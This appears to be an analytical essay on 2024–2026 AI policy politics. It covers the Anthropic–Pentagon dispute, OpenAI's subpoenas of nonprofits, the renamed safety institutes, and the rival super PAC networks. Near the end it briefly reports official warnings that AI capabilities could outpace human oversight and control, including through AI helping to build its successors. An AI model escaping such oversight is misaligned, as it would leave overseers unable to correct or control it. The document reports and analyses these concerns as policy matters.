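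Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's influence. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills, many on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, and SB 53 exempts start-ups from its main duties. But Adam Kovacevich, another critic of AI regulation, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, also thought Anthropic had provoked the industry. He told Rogelberg (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026) that investors created the super PAC Leading the Future in direct response to Anthropic's work on AI laws.

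If Kovacevich is right, the super PAC is good evidence for the countermovement theory, because its founders were reacting to a safety advocate and not just to the cost of a bill. But Ben Horowitz promised in December 2023 to fund pro-technology candidates, eight months before Anthropic gave SB 1047 its qualified support. So Anthropic can't have been the investors' only reason, though it may have made their plans more urgent.

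### OpenAI's subpoenas

A few days before Sacks's post, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, had co-sponsored SB 1047 and worked on SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI had served separate subpoenas on the nonprofit and on Calvin personally in early August.

OpenAI said it was defending itself against Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena, said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't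 fund him. OpenAI also demanded the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees.

Questions about Musk's money were relevant to the lawsuit, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed every document Encode had about SB 53. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes that request and says OpenAI had publicly fought the bill, while Kwon said OpenAI had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in August 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had done both, so the change would have spared it most of the new duties.

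OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Six had no part in the Musk lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. Some of the groups said they had trouble getting insurance afterwards. All of them had criticized OpenAI, especially its restructuring, and one, the San Francisco Foundation, is a general charity. Support for AI safety laws was therefore at most part of the reason OpenAI pursued them.

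### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic was willing to supply AI to the military. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

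Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It also said that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights (Anthropic, 2026). According to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk.'* (2026), the administration objected that a private company was making military policy in place of the government. That objection has some merit, since voters can't remove a company's executives. But a supplier may normally decline a contract if it dislikes the terms, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

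The Pentagon instead threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make the company remove its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks.

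The official letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it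 from defence work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

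The designation is weak evidence of a countermovement against AI safety, even though it did Anthropic more harm than anything Sacks wrote. Anthropic's argument about unreliable weapons was a safety argument, but the company was setting terms for a customer, not lobbying for a law. Surveillance is mainly a civil liberties issue. The California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism, but that criticism concerned the Pentagon's views on using AI, not state regulation.

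### Does regulatory capture explain Anthropic's positions?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, especially rules that keep out competitors. A leading AI company trying to keep out competitors would favour licences and other requirements that small companies can hardly afford. It would also want restrictions on cheaper alternatives to its products and resist rules that burden only the largest developers.

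Anthropic's support for SB 53 does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well, because the law's main duties fall on Anthropic and its biggest rivals. But Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so supporting the law added little burden.

Anthropic's position on open models fits the capture argument better. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies published a letter in support of open weights, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. OpenAI signed it, as did Amazon's cloud business, although Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of quietly lobbying to restrict open models. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. In Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open weight models*, he agrees with much of the letter but doubts that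 wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one) and controls to keep advanced chips from authoritarian governments. All three could help Anthropic. Lehane observed that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than by being the most capable, and such competition threatens a company that charges for closed models. A crackdown on distillation would make Anthropic's models harder to copy, and chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals.

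The measures also make sense for someone who sincerely fears AI, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Anthropic has given up some revenue for its views by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its competitors would be a better test of its sincerity, but the state laws it has supported treat the largest developers much alike. The evidence shows that several of the rules Anthropic wants would give it an advantage, but not that it invented its fears to gain one. In Andreessen's terms, it could be both a Baptist, who sincerely believes in the rules, and a bootlegger, who profits from them.

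### Dissent at OpenAI

Leading the Future said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give a second $25 million in early 2026. Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) that the money never came. Some OpenAI employees had criticised the first $25 million gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

OpenAI tried to distance itself from the gift. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Lehane had told staff in February that the company would not donate to super PACs or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to control its own political spending. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that no outside political group represented its views, and that it had no visibility into Leading the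 Future's operations. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Lehane had helped found the super PAC, which makes the separation less convincing.

Ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He said he felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. He had said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending, but he did not tell staff that he had changed his mind about regulation.

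The employees' opposition continued. In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. One donor, research engineer Cerón Uribe, had spent four years studying how to reduce AI's harms to society. He told WIRED he feared the research would "have gone to waste" without rules to hold companies accountable.

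The employees' donations came to less than 1 per cent of the Brockmans' gift, so their influence probably came from OpenAI's need to keep its researchers. Customers also pressured the company. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, targeted Brockman over his gift to the pro-Trump committee MAGA Inc. In June the campaign said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

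Another major donor was unhappy by October. Hashim and Irwin report that Jay Carney, who works for the investor and Democratic donor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted ever giving to Leading the Future. They suggest that the super PAC had sought donors from both parties and then alienated some with partisan moves. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then, Andreessen and Horowitz had supplied about two-thirds of the money Leading the Future had disclosed, which made the group look more like two investors' project than a representative of the industry.

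## Did AI safety institutions retreat under pressure?

AI safety institutions changed their names, arguments and demands between 2024 and 2026, but organised opposition caused only some of these changes. The opposition had its clearest effect on legislation, where safety advocates settled for transparency rules after SB 1047 failed. Government ministers renamed the official institutes for their own reasons, and the countries hosting the international summits chose broader themes. Some safety groups demanded more in the same period, and by November 2026 Britain's prime minister was warning that humans might lose control of AI.

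### Two institutes drop "safety"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. The British institute grew after its renaming, while the American one stayed small:

| | Before | After |
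|---|---|---|
| British staff | About two dozen researchers in early 2024 | More than 100 technical staff |
| British funding | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of | £66 million a year |
| American funding | Up to $10 million in 2024 | $10 million a year in 2026 |
| Models in published American tests | American models, tested jointly with Britain | Mostly Chinese models |

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) listed four things for the new British institute to test for: dangerous uses of AI, harms to society such as discrimination, weak safeguards, and loss of human control. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said in the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change", but the announcement also ruled out a focus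 on bias or freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name matched what the public expected of the institute and that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute still studies how to control models that do not behave as intended.

The institute therefore dropped the subject AI ethics researchers cared about most and kept the ones safety advocates cared about most. AI Now (2025) also criticised the institute's partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory as a turn towards using AI in defence, where the models' security flaws could endanger the country.

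Kyle acted three days after Vice President Vance's Paris speech against AI safety, which suggests that he wanted to please Washington, but he gave no such reason, and his Labour government had already made AI central to its plans for economic growth. The delay of Labour's AI bill is better evidence of American influence. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, and The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put off the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. If that report is right, the pressure came from a foreign government, which accelerationists had influenced but did not run.

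In the United States, the change of government is the main explanation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The complaint about censorship resembles Marc Andreessen's. But the largest developers had not asked for the institute's removal, and in October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies and organisations that urged Congress to make it permanent.

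Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the "core mission" continued under a new name. MacKenzie was right about tests for weapons and hacking, but Carvao's view better fits the rest of Lutnick's list, which mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems and did not mention loss of control.

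CAISI's worst troubles came a year after it was renamed. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the administration had removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026)). In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked officials to let CAISI resume publishing them. A House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

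ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, by then renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", had stopped publishing its research. The halt was either partial or temporary, since NIST, the centre's parent agency, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in August and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027. The White House had also asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials would soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring more money. By then OpenAI too was asking for more support for the centre, so not all of the industry wanted it weakened.

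### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

The first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about safety. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and to withhold models whose risks they could not reduce enough. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

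American accelerationists probably had little to do with the summits' new names. France had chosen "action" before Trump won the 2024 election. It wanted to attract investment and to discuss work, culture and public-interest AI as well as safety. India emphasised development and wider access to AI. A summit with dozens of governments also needs subjects that matter to countries with no frontier laboratory.

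The broader agenda still had a drawback for safety advocates, because governments at Paris spent little time on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the meeting a missed opportunity. Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* took this and the institute's new name as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards unregulated innovation. However, the British government said it objected because the text lacked "practical clarity" and did not deal adequately with national security. The second objection suggests that Britain had not lost interest in AI's dangers.

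Some of the work begun at Bletchley continued under less prominent names. Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report on AI safety came out before both the Paris and Delhi meetings. The network of national safety institutes also kept working, but replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

### Advocates and funders change their approach

Effective altruism was already a liability before accelerationists had much influence. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its best-known donors, lost his fortune and his reputation when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. The OpenAI board crisis a year later made effective altruism a greater liability. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED that she did not identify with the label and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Some people mocked the remark because her husband, Holden Karnofsky,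 had co-founded Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the same month David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it wanted to help many more donors, having worked mainly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Renaming a charity takes months, so Sacks's attack is very unlikely to have prompted the change. Earlier criticism may have made the old name easier to give up, but the organisation kept funding work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser also linked to effective altruism, announced in 2025 that it would focus more on advanced AI.

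The shift from licensing to transparency owes more to the opposition. In 2023 even Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, published a model bill that would have required permits for the riskiest systems. The group ran out of money the following year. After SB 1047 was vetoed, Scott Wiener dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and won passage of a law based on disclosure.

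But people with opposite views could also support disclosure. In October 2024, about two weeks after the veto, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo argued for it together in Time magazine. Ball had opposed SB 1047, while Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he doubted it would handle advanced AI responsibly. They agreed that the public should know what the laboratories were building, whatever people later decided to do about it. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal transparency standard, arguing that detailed rules would quickly become outdated because testing methods were still developing.

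Opponents made the old message harder to promote, but advocates had separate reasons to change it, including a wish to reach new audiences. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the 2023 statement on extinction, wrote a strategy paper in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and proposed that rival states deter one another from racing to build it, which put the same fear of catastrophe in terms familiar to defence officials. Advocates later emphasised children and jobs, following message tests, news about chatbots and a search for conservative allies against preemption.

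### The groups that asked for more

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had spent two decades on technical research but was pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain, published a plan that October for a 20-year ban on superintelligence. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

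PauseAI also used the moderates' achievements. In August 2025 it organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing a model without promptly providing information about safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments.

The Future of Life Institute increased its demands after two years of organised opposition, while other advocates were settling for disclosure. It had asked for only a six-month pause in 2023, but in October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 call, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

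### Officials talk about catastrophe again

In 2026, American politicians again talked openly about catastrophe. Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote the California and New York laws, ran for Congress, and Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Sanders took up the warnings about self-improving AI and superintelligence.

The change went furthest in Britain. In July the government abolished its technology ministry and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). In October it promised the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to that summer's security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

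On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and they wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government had asked the institute to look for this danger in 2023, when the institute's founding paper listed AI that helps create more powerful AI as a loss-of-control risk.

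Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he attributed his change of stance to the institute's advice and to talks with other leaders and AI companies, some of which wanted governments to intervene. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he promised that when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, he would seek an international AI safety agreement covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He proposed no British licensing law, and companies would still work with the institute voluntarily.

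### Did the radicals help the moderates?

When a radical group improves or worsens the prospects of its moderate allies, sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donors gave moderate American civil rights organisations more money as radical ones became prominent in the 1960s. In online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a faction's radical tactics could increase support for a moderate faction by making it look more reasonable, though a radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

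Most radicals in AI safety make extreme demands but use ordinary tactics, such as petitions, lobbying and lawful protests, so the experiments give little reason to expect them to help much. Stop AI, a small group that has blockaded OpenAI's offices, is an exception, but its tactics also carry risks for everyone else. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from a man once associated with the group. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence.

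Opponents have used radical demands against the AI safety movement. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. That June, Andreessen cited such proposals as proof that the whole cause had become extreme. But the main objections to SB 1047 concerned legal liability and open models, and Newsom did not mention radicals in his reasons for vetoing it.

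The events of 2026 are a poor test, because the summer's incidents moved moderates and radicals at the same time. Amodei's call for a slowdown resembled the pause that campaigners had wanted in 2023, but it came after those incidents. Unexpected allies may have been more useful than extreme demands. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of questions in Parliament, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that "even Steve Bannon, of all people" wants mandatory vetting of models before release. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach, and the minister offered only further conversations.

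## How did each side copy the other's organisations?

AI safety advocates openly built a super PAC network in response to the accelerationists' network, which followed a design from the cryptocurrency industry. There is much less evidence that accelerationists copied AI safety. They complained for years about the fellowships, think tanks and journalism that safety donors funded, but the programmes that most resemble these belong to older organisations that give other reasons for running them.

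### Why opponents come to look alike

When one side builds an effective organisation, its opponents learn what is possible and may lose influence if they don't match it. If one side can spend $10 million against any legislator who opposes it, legislators will lean towards that side, whatever they think of the bill, until the other side can offer comparable help. The other side then has a reason to start its own fund, even if it dislikes money in politics.

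Two organisations can look alike without either having copied the other. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field also grow alike because they face the same laws and hire from the same professions. Here, the law leads groups that want to spend unlimited sums urging votes for federal candidates to set up a super PAC, normally with a nonprofit added if they want to keep donors' names private. Political consultants also carry designs from one client to the next. Better evidence of copying than resemblance alone would be a founder's statement that a group was set up to answer the other side, or a feature that the opponent had and earlier campaigns lacked.

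### The network that critics described in 2023

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, then AI safety's largest donor, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for AI, had one who had come directly from OpenAI.

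Open Philanthropy also supported established think tanks. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and in the spring of 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose co-founder Eric Gastfriend said he was funding the group himself. Gastfriend had helped start an effective altruism group at Harvard. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy also recruited students, with a fellowship that could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year.

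The main critics in Politico's account were not accelerationists. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would distract Congress from bias and privacy, and that licensing would protect the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders had policy interests. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. The document suggests that the programme attracted sympathetic applicants, but it does not show that anyone told them what to write once they were in Congress.

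This kind of influence predated AI safety. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, a precedent that Horizon's defenders cited. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one the former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington, calling it "the same playbook".

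### Did accelerationists build their own?

Accelerationists first responded by drawing attention to the network. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's criticism. It also reported that Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a former Horizon adviser, had told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed export controls and a forthcoming executive action. Under Zald and Useem's "demonstration effect", opponents would imitate such a success.

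The founders of the Alliance for the Future came closest to saying they would copy the AI safety movement's organisations. In their 2024 manifesto, they complained that proposals to restrict AI came from "established research centers, universities, and think tanks" with billions of dollars behind them. They planned to inform lawmakers and journalists about AI's benefits, but advocacy nonprofits are too common for theirs to count as a copy of any particular organisation.

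The evidence of copying is weaker for the fellowships. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* offers conservative policy professionals in Washington eight weeks of part-time meetings with technologists and policy experts. R Street's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* has a similar format, with evening sessions on subjects such as energy and public health. Both organisations existed before Horizon, and neither describes its fellowship as a reply to it. Their programmes also teach people who already work in or around government, whereas Horizon pays people to work there full-time.

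In journalism, AI safety donors helped fund the Tarbell Center, which places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained to NBC News about a Tarbell fellow who had written about the company's legal threats against nonprofits. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell said its donors had no say in coverage, and OpenAI did not comment publicly.

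Accelerationists chose to own media outlets instead of placing reporters in other people's newsrooms. Andreessen Horowitz runs a media operation, and OpenAI bought the technology talk show TBPN. The Nation (2026) calls this "going direct", or bypassing journalists through blogs and podcasts that a company controls. In *What is New Media?* (Torenberg, Danco and colleagues, 2025), the Andreessen Horowitz team traces its approach to Creative Artists Agency, the Hollywood talent agency that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had in mind when they founded the firm in 2009, long before anyone funded AI safety reporting on this scale.

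### The cryptocurrency model

The accelerationists' main political organisation also had a model outside the AI dispute, a super PAC called Fairshake. Cryptocurrency companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, financed it in the 2024 elections. It had one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it could reward friends and punish opponents in either party. Its advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that this strategy aims to change what politicians expect to happen to them, not to persuade voters about the industry. An advertisement can therefore praise or attack a candidate over inflation or healthcare.

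Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Both might have lost anyway, but the threat of similar spending could still influence other politicians if they thought the money had decided those races.

Leading the Future announced its launch in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was already a spokesman for Fairshake. The other, Zac Moffatt, had co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Moore (2025) noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that they planned to use the same mix of super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups as the cryptocurrency campaign, and similar scorecards for candidates. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build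 American AI, had also worked at Targeted Victory, as had the vice president who ran the cryptocurrency scorecards. Transformer is not a neutral observer, since it began as a project within Tarbell, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, but the careers it traced are on the public record.

The founders, Vlasto and Moffatt, warned of "a vast force out there" that wanted to slow AI and create a patchwork of regulation, and they called their own side "the counterforce" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*). This supports the idea that they organised against a movement, although their description of that force could include any state legislator with an AI bill. It doesn't suggest that they learned their methods from the movement.

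Besides Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, the early backers included the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. According to NOTUS, in 2025 the central committee gave $5 million each to Think Big (which backs Democrats), American Mission (which backs Republicans) and Build American AI. Conway, a Democratic donor, also gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, while Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission. The central committee gave Think Big and American Mission another $5 million each in early 2026 (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*) and $10 million each that spring (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

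### Public First's answer

Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First in November 2025. Carson also led Americans for Responsible Innovation. He had worked at the Defense Department and in academia, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). *New bipartisan super PAC network aims to put the brakes on AI*, on the Institute for Family Studies website, lists countering the industry's "$100 million spending blitz" as one of the founders' purposes. In a press release quoted by Axios, Carson later called the work "the project to counter anti-regulatory voices in our democracy".

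| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Central super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First PAC |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; the Brockmans | Anthropic; Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff |
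| Main aim | One light national framework instead of state AI laws | Transparency from leading developers, and no preemption without stronger federal safeguards |

Public First's matching parts and stated purpose are good evidence that it was a response to Leading the Future. Its use of a separate committee for each party is weaker evidence, because that design came from Fairshake. A committee that helps Democrats would also be an awkward ally in a Republican primary, so separate committees make sense whoever used them first. Fairshake's donors are also hard to assign to one side. The cryptocurrency company Ripple was one of its largest contributors, and Gage lists among Public First's allies a group financed by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple.

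Money moves through the two networks differently. Leading the Future's central super PAC collects large gifts, reports the donors' names and passes money to its affiliates, including its nonprofit. Public First's parent organisation is a nonprofit, which raises most of the network's money and doesn't have to name its donors.

Eth argued that Public First could compete without matching its rival's budget, because each extra dollar of campaign spending achieves less than the one before. If influence rose with the square root of spending, for example, a group that spent half as much would have 71 per cent as much influence. Eth also thought that a well-funded group on the other side would surprise politicians more, because they had always known the AI industry might spend heavily against them. Once both sides had money, candidates would have little reason to defy voters, most of whom wanted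 regulation.

Voters' views also made Fairshake's methods riskier for Leading the Future. Most people had no strong opinion about cryptocurrency, but Carson told NOTUS that AI was a technology "that everyone has a view on". *The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI* (Piper, 2026) gives the example of Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who gained support in his congressional race after Leading the Future attacked him.

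### Groups that left the two-party design

The organisations that joined later were less interested in appearing bipartisan. The progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). They presented it as an answer to Leading the Future but did not copy its paired committees. Thomas spoke of stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector (Blavity), a message unlikely to help Republican candidates. However, one of the group's general-election targets was a Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California.

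Tomorrow Together was openly Democratic and used AI as a campaign issue against Republicans, whereas Public First tried to make it politically safe for members of both parties to support AI safeguards. Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. They launched it in September 2026 and first planned to spend $4 million against four House Republicans, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). In October they added $2.5 million in advertisements against two Republican senators (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

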